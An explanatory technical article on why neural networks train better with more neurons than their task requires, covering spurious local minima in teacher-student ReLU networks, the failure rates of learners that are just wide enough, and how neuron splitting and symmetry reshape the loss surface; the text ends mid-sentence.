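# Why neural networks are trained larger than their task requires, and why small control policies can fail to learn

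## What it means for a network to be larger than its task requires

Neural networks usually train more reliably when they have more adjustable numbers than the task needs. Practitioners call such networks overparameterised and routinely build them. It is less settled why this works and how much of the extra size is needed for training. Size matters especially for control policies, the networks that choose actions for a robot or a game-playing program, because a small policy is easier to check by mathematical proof.

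### Losses, slopes and the places where training stops

A neural network is a function made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results (often with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Much of the relevant theory uses the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons sit in layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, written together as $\theta$. With $d$ inputs, one layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, a single output and no biases, the network computes

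$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max\{0,\, w_j^\top x\},$$

and has $m(d+1)$ parameters: $d$ input weights and one output weight for each neuron.

Training a network means choosing its parameters $\theta$. *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019) sets out the standard formulation, which uses $n$ examples with known answers and a loss $F(\theta)$, the average discrepancy between the network's outputs and those answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla F(\theta_t)$, where $\nabla F$ is the slope of the loss at the current parameters and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step uses only local information, so the shape of the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the parameters) determines where gradient descent ends up.

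A global minimum is a parameter setting with the lowest loss anywhere. A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves, and it is spurious if a better setting exists elsewhere. At a saddle point the slope is zero, but some small changes still lower the loss. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example $(vw-1)^2$, a loss with two parameters, $v$ and $w$. Every setting with $vw=1$ is a global minimum. At $v=w=0$ the slope is zero and the loss is 1, but raising both parameters slightly lowers the loss. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and a small nudge is enough to leave it.

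Adding a ReLU to the same example makes the problem worse. Let the output be $v\max\{0,w\}$, with input 1 and correct answer 1. Whenever $w$ is negative, the output is zero, the loss is 1, and small changes to either parameter have no effect. All these settings are spurious local minima, and together they form a plateau, a flat region where gradient descent stops because the gradient is zero. The loss can still reach zero from the plateau without ever rising, if $v$ is first made positive and $w$ is then increased past zero until $vw = 1$.

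In a bad basin, unlike on a plateau, the loss must rise before it can reach its lowest value, whichever path is taken. Sun and colleagues define this precisely as a spurious valley, a connected component of the set of parameters with loss at most $c$ that contains no global minimum. The distinction matters because some theorems rule out bad basins in wide networks but still allow spurious local minima on plateaus.

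### Policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of a list of correct answers. After each action, the environment gives the agent a new observation and a numerical reward, and the agent has to find out which behaviour leads to high reward. Its policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a network, maps what it observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount $\gamma$ of at most 1 can make later rewards count for less. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$.

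Policy gradient methods use gradient ascent to maximize the expected return $J(\theta)$, with the update $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla J(\theta)$. They can therefore get stuck at local maxima rather than local minima, and "local optimum" covers both. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that these methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common classes of policy, but this doesn't guarantee a good policy. He also notes that the gradient estimate can have very high variance. The usual remedy is to train a second network, called the value network or critic, to predict the return. The policy then learns from the difference between the actual outcome and the critic's prediction.

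An agent's policy and critic can be different sizes. Only the policy has to run after training, so the critic can be as large as desired.

### Two yardsticks of size

"Larger than required" needs something to measure against, and researchers use two different things.

One way to judge a network's size is against the amount of training data. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) places a model in the overparameterised regime when it has more free parameters than training examples. This is like counting unknowns and equations, since each example imposes roughly one equation on the parameters. With $m$ parameters and $n<m$ examples, there is typically a surface of exact solutions, which has dimension $m-n$ in a result the paper cites. The loss then no longer determines which function the network learns, and the details of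 the training algorithm do. Some theorems use a much stricter count, requiring as many neurons in the last hidden layer as there are examples.

A network's size can also be compared with the function it has to learn. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, define overparameterisation as the use of more neurons than a good predictor needs. To make this exact, experimenters use a target network (the "teacher" in the papers) to generate the correct outputs, and train a second network, the learner (the "student"), to match it. If the target has $k$ neurons, a learner with more than $k$ is overparameterised relative to the target. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, warn that this can differ from the way practitioners use the word. In their set-up, comparing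 the network's size with the amount of data is meaningless, because the loss is averaged over the entire input distribution rather than a finite training set.

A network can have more neurons than its target requires but fewer parameters than training examples. In one experiment in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), the target has 5 neurons and the learner has 10, with 5 inputs and 100 training examples. At six parameters per neuron, the learner has about 60 parameters. Conversely, a learner with 5 neurons and only 20 training examples would be overparameterised relative to the data, with 30 parameters, but would have no more neurons than the target needs.

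Confusing the different measures of excess size makes evidence hard to interpret. The same paper compares learners of width 5, 10 and 100, again with 5 inputs and 100 examples. Width 5 missed the global optimum and width 100 reached it. But going from width 10 to 100 both adds ninety neurons and raises the number of parameters above the number of examples (about 600 against 100), so the comparison cannot show which kind of excess was responsible.

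Modern networks are also not always overparameterised relative to their data, and by simple counting some of the largest in use are small for theirs. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 257 language models whose developers state both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter below one billion parameters, 1,040 between one and ten billion, and 210 between ten and a hundred billion. These counts include repeated passes over the same text, but even four passes would leave the middle group with about 260 distinct tokens per parameter.

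Except in experiments with a planted target, nobody can directly tell whether a network is larger than its task requires, because nobody knows the smallest network that does the same job. This is also true of a network that controls a walking robot. Experiments can only give an upper bound on the size required. If a smaller network does the same job, the larger one was bigger than necessary.

### Four reasons why a small network may do badly

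A local optimum is one of four possible reasons a small policy performs poorly, though it is the one people tend to name. Sun divides the error on new data into representation, optimisation and generalisation error, and Zhao (2026) still starts from this division in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Reinforcement learning adds a fourth problem, data collection, for example when a robot has to fetch a key in one room and open a door in another.

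With too few neurons, the policy may be unable to express the solution. There may be no parameter values that let it distinguish all the junctions in the building, in which case no amount of training will help.

Or a good setting exists and training does not find it. This is the only failure that can be a local optimum in the strict sense, and even here some care is needed. Sun and colleagues split the optimisation error into two parts,

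$$F(\hat w)-F^*=[F(\hat w)-F(w^\infty)]+[F(w^\infty)-F^*],$$

where $\hat w$ is the setting that training delivered, $w^\infty$ the one it would reach given unlimited time, and $F^*$ the lowest possible loss. The first bracket is unfinished business, such as slow progress past a saddle. Only the second bracket measures a genuine trap. A researcher who stops a run early and finds a high loss has measured the sum.

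A policy can also fit its training situations and generalise poorly. For example, a robot may handle the ten floor plans it practised on and fail on an eleventh. Large networks often generalise well even when they fit their data exactly, although classical statistics would predict this failure in networks that are too large, not too small. E and colleagues explain that some of the exact solutions perform very poorly on new data, but training somehow tends to select better ones. They add that overfitting does occur at extreme sizes. For language models, which have far fewer parameters than training tokens, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derive bounds on the gap between training and test performance. These bounds tighten as models grow with the ratio of parameters to training tokens held constant.

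Finally, the agent may never collect the data it needs. If the only reward comes from opening the door, and the robot never carries the key there, every return it observes is zero. Murphy calls this the sparse reward problem. A basic policy gradient estimate weights each action by the return that followed, so the estimate is also zero, whether the policy has ten neurons or ten thousand. The remedy is better exploration, because the cause is missing experience, even though the result looks just like a plateau.

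Failures of expression and failures of training are especially easy to confuse because both leave a high loss on the training data. Telling them apart requires showing that a good parameter setting exists for a network of that exact size. Planted targets guarantee this when the learner and the target network have the same width. If the loss also averages over all possible inputs, generalisation is not a factor, and no agent has to gather data, so any failure must come from training. However, these problems are small and artificial, and very different from controlling a robot.

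### How strong is the claim?

"Networks must be heavily overparameterised" runs together three claims of very different strength:

- Extra size helps.
- Some extra size is necessary if gradient descent is to succeed reliably.
- Heavy extra size is necessary.

The weakest of these claims is hard to dispute. Sun and colleagues reproduce results for ResNet-56, an image-recognition network, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times its original width. The test error is 13.31% at the original width and falls to 10.26%, 9.69% and 8.70% as the network widens. Test error depends on what a network can express, how well it trains and how well it generalises, so these figures alone do not show that the wider networks were easier to train. The earlier ReLU example isolates one training effect. A single neuron whose $w$ starts at random, with either sign equally likely, begins on the plateau half the time. With ten such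 neurons side by side, the chance that all of them begin there is about one in a thousand.

Some tasks can be learned without extra size. Safran and colleagues point to earlier work on a one-neuron learner and a one-neuron target, where gradient methods provably reach the global optimum under mild assumptions. A more defensible claim is that networks need extra size to train reliably on typical tasks with many neurons. Whether that holds depends on how often just-sufficient networks fail from random starting points. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a spurious local minimum that persists however many neurons the learner has, so no width guarantees a loss surface without such minima. Width may still change how often training ends in one.

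Theorems are the usual support for making a network much larger than its task requires. A proof that gradient descent succeeds in an enormous network shows that the extra size is sufficient, but it does not show that a modest network would fail. Safran and colleagues observe that the vast majority of theoretical papers assume a large excess, while experiments suggest that a very mild excess, sometimes one or two neurons, is often enough.

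How much extra size training requires matters to anyone who wants to verify a policy. Formal verification means proving that the policy satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, and this gets harder as the network grows. If extra size helps but isn't necessary, one can train the small policy directly and restart training when it fails. If a few spare neurons are necessary, the proof has to cover a slightly larger network. If many are necessary, the network that one can train may be too large to verify, and one would then need some method other than ordinary training to transfer its behaviour to a smaller network.

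## How often networks with just enough neurons fail to train

### An example with two neurons

Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value function exactly, since $|x|=\max\{0,x\}+\max\{0,-x\}$. One neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. Even so, training a two-neuron network to compute this function fails from half of all random initializations.

Let the learner compute

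$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,w_i x\},$$

where only the weights $w_i$ change during training. The input $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the loss is half the mean squared error. A neuron with a positive weight is active only for positive inputs, and a neuron with a negative weight only for negative inputs. Write $p$ for the sum of the positive weights and $q$ for the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The learner then outputs $px$ when $x$ is positive and $q|x|$ when it is negative. Positive and negative inputs each contribute one half to the average of $x^2$, which gives

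$$L=\tfrac12\left[\tfrac12(p-1)^2+\tfrac12(q-1)^2\right]=\frac{(p-1)^2}{4}+\frac{(q-1)^2}{4}.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to each positive weight is $(p-1)/2$, so the positive weights all move by equal amounts and stop when $p=1$. The negative weights likewise move together and stop when $q=1$. If a two-neuron learner starts with weights 0.3 and −0.2, both grow in size until they reach 1 and −1, and the loss falls from about 0.28 to zero. If the weights start at 0.3 and 0.2 instead, they grow until they add up to 1, at 0.55 and 0.45. Neither neuron responds to negative inputs, so $q$ stays at 0 and the loss stays at 1/4. Always guessing the average of $|x|$ would give a lower loss, about 0.18.

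With random signs, all $n$ weights start on the same side of zero with probability $2\cdot 2^{-n}=2^{1-n}$. This is 50% for two neurons, 25% for three and about 0.2% for ten. The calculation assumes the starting weights are small. If they are all positive and add up to more than 1, training shrinks them, and one may cross zero and escape.

Training gets stuck on a plateau rather than in a bad basin. Raising the first weight from 0.55 to 1 while lowering the second from 0.45 to 0 would keep their sum at 1 and the loss at 1/4. Pushing the second weight below zero would then lower the loss. Gradient descent doesn't take this route because the loss is flat along it until the second weight changes sign.

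### Traps in networks of six to twenty neurons

A network with one input has only two directions in which a neuron can point. With more inputs a neuron can turn gradually from one direction to another, so one might hope that training would correct a bad start. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that it often doesn't. They planted a target with $k$ neurons and trained a learner with $n$ neurons to minimise

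$$F(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\tfrac12\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,w_i^\top x\}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\{0,v_i^\top x\}\right)^2\right].$$

The target's weight vectors $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Inputs are Gaussian, neither network has biases, and every output weight stays at 1. When $n=k$, setting each $w_i$ equal to $v_i$ gives zero loss, so any failure must come from training. The average over all inputs has an exact formula, since the expected product of two neurons depends only on the lengths of their weight vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

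$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,w^\top x\}\max\{0,v^\top x\}\right]=\frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\left(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\right).$$

To tell real traps from slow runs, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the slope was almost zero and then had a computer check the result, using arithmetic without rounding errors. The computer bounded three quantities: the size of the remaining slope, $\varepsilon$; the smallest curvature in any direction, $\lambda$; and the rate at which the curvature changes nearby, $B$. At a distance $t$ from the final setting, the loss exceeds its value there by at least

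$$\frac{\lambda t^2}{2}-\frac{B t^3}{6}-\varepsilon t.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, this is positive at some small distance in every direction. The loss at that distance is then higher than at the final setting, so the point with the lowest loss within that distance is a local minimum. The minimum is spurious because the loss there is well above zero.

The proof covers targets of 6 to 20 neurons when the learner has the same width, and targets of 8 neurons and of 10 to 19 neurons when the learner has one extra neuron. Adding more inputs does not remove these minima. With enough inputs, nearly every randomly chosen target of these sizes has them too, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Unlike the plateau in the $|x|$ example, the verified minima are bad basins in the strict sense, because they curve upwards in every direction and any way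 out must first raise the loss.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes to measure how often training ends in a spurious local minimum. Huang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 10,000 starts per combination. They solved equations for the overlaps between weight vectors, which are enough to determine the loss, rather than simulating the weights themselves. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a spurious local minimum.

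| Neurons in target | Equal width, 1,000 starts | Equal width, 10,000 starts | One extra neuron, 1,000 starts | One extra neuron, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 13 | 73.0% | 63.9% | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 20.9% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

Safran and Shamir found no traps with fewer than six neurons. From six neurons up, the failure rate for learners as wide as their target rises, reaching 94% at 20 neurons. The two experiments mostly agree at equal width, but Huang and colleagues found traps noticeably more often than Safran and Shamir did when the learner had one extra neuron. Safran and Shamir used as many inputs as target neurons, while the equations describe the limit of very many inputs, which may explain some of the difference.

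A trapped learner is still quite close to the target. At 17 neurons, the average loss in the traps was 0.027, while always guessing the target's mean would give about 2.9, so a trapped learner reproduces roughly 99% of the variation in the target's output. The best linear function would give a loss of about 0.77. Safran and Shamir note that the loss in the traps tends to grow with network size. It rises from 0.021 at 8 neurons to 0.033 at 20, but the variation in the target grows faster, so the relative error shrinks. These failure rates therefore measure how often training misses the exact solution, and don't show that nine out of ten networks were useless.

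### Why a neuron stays pointed the wrong way

The smallest trap Safran and Shamir found has six neurons, and three of their 1,000 runs ended in it. The six target directions are the coordinate axes. Five of the learner's neurons nearly match their axes, with a weight of 0.99 where the target has 1. The sixth has a weight of −0.60 on the remaining axis, so it points away from the direction it should match. Huang and colleagues call such a neuron anti-aligned.

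An identity that *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* uses helps to explain why the sixth neuron doesn't turn round. Any ReLU splits into a linear part and an absolute-value part:

$$\max\{0,z\}=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|.$$

Reversing a neuron's weight vector flips the sign of its linear part and leaves its absolute-value part unchanged. An anti-aligned neuron can therefore contribute much of the right absolute-value part while its linear part is wrong. Linear parts add up across neurons, so the other neurons can compensate for the error. In the six-neuron trap, each of the five aligned neurons has a weight of 0.31 on the sixth axis, where its weight should be zero. The weights on that axis add up to $-0.60+5\times0.31\approx0.94$, close to the target's 1.

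Huang and colleagues describe how this compensation holds the error in place. The aligned neurons shift to offset the anti-aligned ones until the slope of the loss is zero, so training no longer turns the anti-aligned neurons back. The same paper on skip connections shows that the loss is exactly the sum of an error in the absolute-value parts and one eighth of the squared difference between the two networks' summed weight vectors. For the six-neuron trap, the second term contributes only about 0.0005 of a total loss of 0.025. The rest comes from the absolute-value parts, because the five aligned neurons no longer point exactly along their axes.

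In larger networks, several neurons can be anti-aligned at once. Their number largely determines the final loss, so the losses cluster at a few levels. With 17 neurons in both networks, 27.5% of runs ended with one anti-aligned neuron, 29.1% with two, 18.9% with three and 7.6% with four. The aligned neurons have to compensate for the anti-aligned ones, and the arrangement becomes unstable when too many are anti-aligned.

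If the wrong linear part is the problem, a network that can correct it separately should avoid this kind of trap. A skip connection allows this without extra neurons by adding a learned linear function of the inputs directly to the output. In the $|x|$ example, even a learner whose weights are all positive can then reach the exact answer, because $2\max\{0,x\}-x=|x|$. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* proves a more general result for targets with positive output weights whose neuron directions all lie in a single plane. If the learner has a skip connection and is at least as wide as the target, there are no spurious minima with non-negative output weights. For targets whose directions do not fit in a plane, this is still a conjecture.

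How often training fails also depends on the activation function. In *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023) studied neurons that square their input, computing $(w^\top x)^2$ instead of a ReLU. Flipping the sign of $w$ doesn't change the output, so such a neuron cannot point the wrong way. They proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches zero loss from almost every random start if the learner has at least as many neurons as the target.

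Huang and colleagues also tried a smooth S-shaped activation with 12 neurons. In a few runs, they found local minima but no anti-aligned neurons. They did find anti-aligned neurons with a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.01. Both tests kept the length of each weight vector fixed and were too small to show how often training fails with either activation. The results suggest that anti-alignment depends on the shape of the activation, but that local minima in general do not.

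### What one or two extra neurons change

Huang and colleagues counted how many of 10,000 runs reached the global minimum when the target had 17 neurons. When the learner also had 17 neurons, 13.09% of runs did. One extra neuron raised this to 59.29%, and two raised it to 99.63%.

One extra neuron eliminated every trap with a single anti-aligned neuron, but traps with more of them remained. Of the runs with 18 neurons, 2.1% ended with two anti-aligned neurons, 10.8% with three and 9.0% with four. These traps differ from the old ones by more than an added idle neuron, so the analysis of neuron splitting by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir does not cover them. With 19 neurons, about 0.4% of runs still ended in such traps.

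A comparison of training methods in the same paper gives different success rates for plain gradient descent: 13.25% with 17 neurons, 64.18% with 18 and only 77.50% with 19. When the output weights were also trainable, the rates were 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48%. The consistent result at equal width shows that the fixed output weights did not cause the failures. The benefit of a second extra neuron is less certain. The low rate of 77.50% might be due to slow runs that stopped too early, rather than traps. Safran and Shamir found no traps in any learner with two or more extra neurons, up to a width of 20, which supports the higher rates.

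Adding two neurons to 17 makes the network about 12% wider. This is mild overparameterisation, far less than in theorems that require a neuron for every training example. But a fixed number of spare neurons evidently helps less as the target grows. With one extra neuron, the failure rate in Safran and Shamir's experiments rises from 0.1% for a target of 8 neurons to 49.1% for a target of 19, and even two may well stop being enough somewhere beyond 20. A fixed percentage might work for larger targets, but the experiments stop at 20 neurons, so they can't settle this.

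Instead of adding width, one can retrain the small network from new random starts. With a 13.09% chance of success each time, 33 independent starts give a 99% chance that at least one reaches the global minimum. At 20 neurons, where Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 5.21%, reaching the same 99% chance takes 87 starts. This is practical for networks of this size, but less so as the success rate keeps falling or if a single run requires a lot of computation.

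### Harder targets and finite data

All these experiments use Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer and a known target. Most of them also use perpendicular target directions and networks without biases. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, drop several of these simplifications. Their learners have biases and trainable output weights, and they learn from a large but finite dataset. The experiments compare three kinds of target:

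- In the first, the neurons point in directions as different as possible, and half of the output weights are positive and half negative.
- In the second, which is the usual choice in theoretical work, the directions are random and there are no biases.
- In the third, all the neurons point into a narrow cone and have the same output weight, and they differ mainly in their biases.

Learners as wide as the target did best on targets with very different neurons and worst on targets with similar ones, in almost every setting. This held for ReLU and for two smooth activations. Success became rarer as the number of target neurons grew from 2 to 16, as in the earlier experiments, and more common as the number of inputs grew. It also varied a good deal between individual targets of the same kind. Two targets of equal size can therefore differ greatly in how easily a learner finds them, so the size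 of the smallest sufficient network only partly predicts whether training will succeed.

Training on finite data can also fail in a way that training on unlimited Gaussian inputs cannot. A ReLU neuron with a bias bends the output at one boundary in the input space. If training pushes this boundary beyond the last data point, the neuron is either off for every example or on for every example. It then adds no bend to the function on the data, and if it is off, it receives no gradient. Sandbrink and colleagues call such neurons out of bounds. Gaussian inputs have unlimited range, so some always lie beyond the boundary and can move it back. Safran and Shamir's experiments average over all Gaussian inputs, so they do not capture this kind of failure.

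Targets with similar neurons often caused the boundaries of the learner's neurons to move outside the data. Targets with very different neurons more often led to failures in which every boundary was still within the data. In the simplest case, the target has two neurons with output weights of opposite sign, and both of the learner's neurons can settle on the same one, leaving the other unmatched.

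Sandbrink and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which learners rarely matched hard targets even with twice as many neurons. These results limit how far one can generalise from the success of two extra neurons with perpendicular targets, and they give little support for adding neurons as a remedy. Changing how fast different parameters learned worked better. Many more learners of just sufficient width succeeded when the output weights learned faster and the biases more slowly, because the output weights could correct a wrong sign before the neuron had drifted out of bounds. Switching to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, did not raise the success rate.

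In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, the spurious minimum that persists at every width arises with a target of only three neurons, which have two inputs and directions at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. The minimum is strict in a learner with three neurons. It remains a local minimum in a wider learner if several neurons share the direction of one of the original three and divide its weight between them. By comparison, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima for perpendicular targets below six neurons. The three-neuron construction proves that the minimum exists but doesn't show how often training would end there.

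### Deep, narrow networks

A single inactive layer can make a deep network fail to train. If every ReLU neuron in one layer outputs zero for all inputs, the whole network computes a constant. The gradient cannot reach that layer's weights or those of earlier layers, so training can only adjust the constant.

Narrow layers make this more likely, for much the same reason that a small learner often fails on $|x|$. When random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, all the neurons in a narrow layer can easily start on the wrong side of zero. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) calculates the probability that a ReLU network is already constant before training begins. With ten layers, the probability is more than 60% at a width of three, more than 10% at five, and about 1% at ten.

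*An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) examines networks close to the theoretical minimum width. With $n$ inputs, ReLU networks of width $n+1$ can approximate any continuous function if they are deep enough, but networks of width $n$ cannot. In experiments at width $n+1$, adding layers at first improved the approximation noticeably. With more inputs, however, there seemed to be a depth beyond which neurons died and the trained networks became constant. Extra layers let a narrow network represent more functions, but they also add places where training can fail. A constant network is a far worse failure than a trap in the 17-neuron experiments, because its output does not depend on its input.

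## How extra neurons remove traps from the loss surface

### Splitting one neuron into two

A network is in a strict trap when every small change to its parameters raises the loss. An extra neuron makes new small changes possible. Their effect is easiest to see when the added neuron starts as a copy of an existing one.

A neuron with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$ contributes $a\,\sigma(w^\top x)$ to the output, where $\sigma$ is the activation. If we replace it with two neurons that both have input weights $w$, with output weights $\beta a$ and $(1-\beta)a$, their contributions add up to the old one, so the network still computes the same function. If the gradient was zero before the split, it stays zero, because the slope for each copy's input weights is $\beta$ or $1-\beta$ times the old slope, and the slopes for the output weights don't change.

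The copies can now move apart. Shift the first copy's input weights by $(1-\beta)tu$ and the second's by $-\beta tu$, where $u$ is some direction and $t$ is small. The first-order effects on the output cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta f\approx\tfrac12\,\beta(1-\beta)\,t^2\,a\,\sigma''(w^\top x)\,(u^\top x)^2 .$$

Write $e$ for the error, the network's output minus the correct answer. The loss $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[e^2]$ then changes by

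$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,\beta(1-\beta)\,t^2\;u^\top M u,\qquad M=a\,\mathbb{E}\left[e\,\sigma''(w^\top x)\,xx^\top\right].$$

If $u^\top Mu$ is negative for some direction $u$, the loss falls for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so the former minimum is now a saddle point.

The original neuron could not escape the minimum this way. Moving its weights by $tu$ changes the loss by $\tfrac12t^2\,u^\top(G+M)u$, where $G=a^2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(w^\top x)^2xx^\top]$ comes from the first-order change in the neuron's output. The $G$ term is never negative, and at a minimum it is large enough to offset any negative contribution from $M$. When two copies move in opposite directions, their first-order changes in output cancel, which leaves only the $M$ term.

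A very small network shows this in numbers. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, classify every critical point (every setting with zero gradient) of networks that have one input, biases and neurons that cube their input, when the target is a straight line. Let the target be $x$, with inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$. A single neuron then has a spurious local minimum at $1.4x^3$. The loss there is 0.027, compared with 0.167 for always answering zero. Now split the neuron into two copies of $0.7x^3$ and shift their biases by $t$ and $-t$:

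$$0.7(x+t)^3+0.7(x-t)^3=1.4x^3+4.2t^2x .$$

The trapped network was too flat around zero, and the new term adds some of the missing slope. The loss falls by about $0.22t^2$.

An uneven split can preserve the trap. With $\beta=1.5$, the copies are $2.1x^3$ and $-0.7x^3$, the factor $\beta(1-\beta)$ is negative, and moving the copies apart raises the loss. In the classification by Ibragimov and colleagues, the same pattern holds at every width. A network that computes $1.4x^3$ is at a spurious minimum only if exactly one neuron slopes the same way as the target and all the others slope against it. If two or more slope the same way as the target, the network is at a saddle. The trap therefore still exists in a network of a thousand neurons, but only if 999 of them slope against the target.

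### Splitting in ReLU networks

A ReLU is linear except at its kink, so for ReLU neurons $M$ depends only on the errors at the boundary $w^\top x=0$, where the neuron switches on. When two copies of a neuron turn in opposite directions, their boundaries separate. Their combined output rises between the boundaries and stays the same elsewhere, because $\max\{0,z+s\}+\max\{0,z-s\}$ is greater than $2\max\{0,z\}$ when $|z|<|s|$ and equal to it otherwise. Splitting a neuron with a positive output weight therefore lowers the loss if the network's output is too low, on a suitable average, along that neuron's boundary.

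This doesn't help in the earlier $|x|$ example. With one input and no biases, the boundary is the single point $x=0$, where every neuron outputs zero whatever its weight, so $M$ is zero. A third neuron reduces the failure rate from 50% to 25% only because it adds another chance for a neuron to start on the correct side.

With more inputs, splitting a neuron can remove traps. Safran and colleagues analysed the planted targets with perpendicular directions, where the output weights stay at 1 and a split replaces $w$ with $\beta w$ and $(1-\beta)w$. They considered a spurious minimum of a learner with no more neurons than the target's $k$, and assumed that the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most $k$. They proved that at least one neuron then has a suitable negative direction, so splitting it produces a saddle for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta=0$ or $1$, one of the two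 neurons has zero weights, and the result isn't a local minimum either.

The condition on lengths makes sense, because a learner with short weight vectors has low output and is more likely to fall below the target along a boundary. Safran and colleagues could not prove that every minimum meets the condition, so they tested it for each width from 6 to 100, with 500 ordinary runs and 100 that started from very long weight vectors. Every minimum they found met it, usually with a total slightly below $k$. In the six-neuron trap described earlier, the lengths add up to about 5.8. Every neuron in every minimum they found also had a negative direction, so splitting any of them would open a way out, which is a stronger result than the theorem's.

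The theorem only concerns copies of traps from the smaller network. A wider network can also have new traps, as the failures with one extra neuron in the previous section show. The theorem does not apply to the three-neuron target whose spurious minimum persists at every width, because three directions cannot all be perpendicular with only two inputs. Since that minimum survives splitting, $M$ cannot have a negative direction for the neurons that the construction splits.

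### Many copies of the same solution

Swapping two neurons along with their output weights changes the parameters but not the function. Because of this permutation symmetry, a solution with 17 different neurons appears at 17! (about $3.6\times10^{14}$) separate points in parameter space.

These copies need not have traps between them. In the earlier example $(vw-1)^2$, the solutions form two separate branches, and only the saddle at the origin lies between them. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) point out in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* that the common intuition that traps form between copies is not a proof.

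An extra neuron also connects solutions that differ only in the order of their neurons. Safran and colleagues prove that at any exact solution in their setting, each learner neuron points along a target direction, and the lengths of the neurons that share a direction add up to 1. A two-neuron learner with a two-neuron target therefore has two isolated solutions. With a third neuron, one learner neuron can shrink from length 1 to 0 while another grows from 0 to 1 in the same direction, and the learner remains an exact solution throughout. These changes trace six line segments, which form a closed loop containing both original solutions, each with a neuron of length 0 added. For larger targets, one extra neuron likewise connects all the reordered solutions.

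Extra neurons make the solutions easier to find but flatten the surface around them. When learner and target have equal width, the curvature at a solution is at least $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.09$ in every direction. Safran and colleagues show that with any extra neurons, the surface is not even convex near a solution that has no idle neurons. It still curves upwards in most directions, but if two neurons that share a target direction move sideways by $t$ in opposite directions, the loss rises only in proportion to $t^3$, and gradient descent slows greatly as it approaches zero loss. This slowdown might account for some of the 19-neuron runs that plain gradient descent failed to finish in the previous section.

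*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the flat directions that splitting creates and examines the remaining curvature. The speed of training depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The direction with the largest curvature limits how big a step gradient descent can take, so when the ratio is high, progress along the direction with the smallest curvature takes many steps.

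Suppose an exact solution has a neuron with one input weight and one output weight, with curvatures of 16 and 1 and no interaction between them, so the condition number is 16. Now split the neuron into $m$ copies with equal output weights. The curvature for the input weights falls by a factor of $m$, because each copy contributes only $1/m$ of the output, while the curvature for the output weights rises by a factor of $m$. With four copies, both curvatures are 4 and the condition number is 1. More copies would overshoot, and 16 copies would reverse the original imbalance. Sareen and colleagues prove that splitting generally acts like rescaling each parameter separately, which helps most when the steep and shallow directions line up with individual parameters.

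The experiments trained learners with 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer to match targets with 8. Increasing the width steadily reduced the condition number, the largest curvature and the number of training steps, with both ReLU and sigmoid (S-shaped) activations. Conditioning also improved with width for small image classifiers that could not fully fit their data. The theorems show that wider networks have better-conditioned solutions, but only the experiments provide evidence that training finds them.

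Sareen and colleagues also estimate the probability $P_n$ that a random starting point lies within $\epsilon$ of a solution when the learner has $n$ neurons. For one input and one output, they derive

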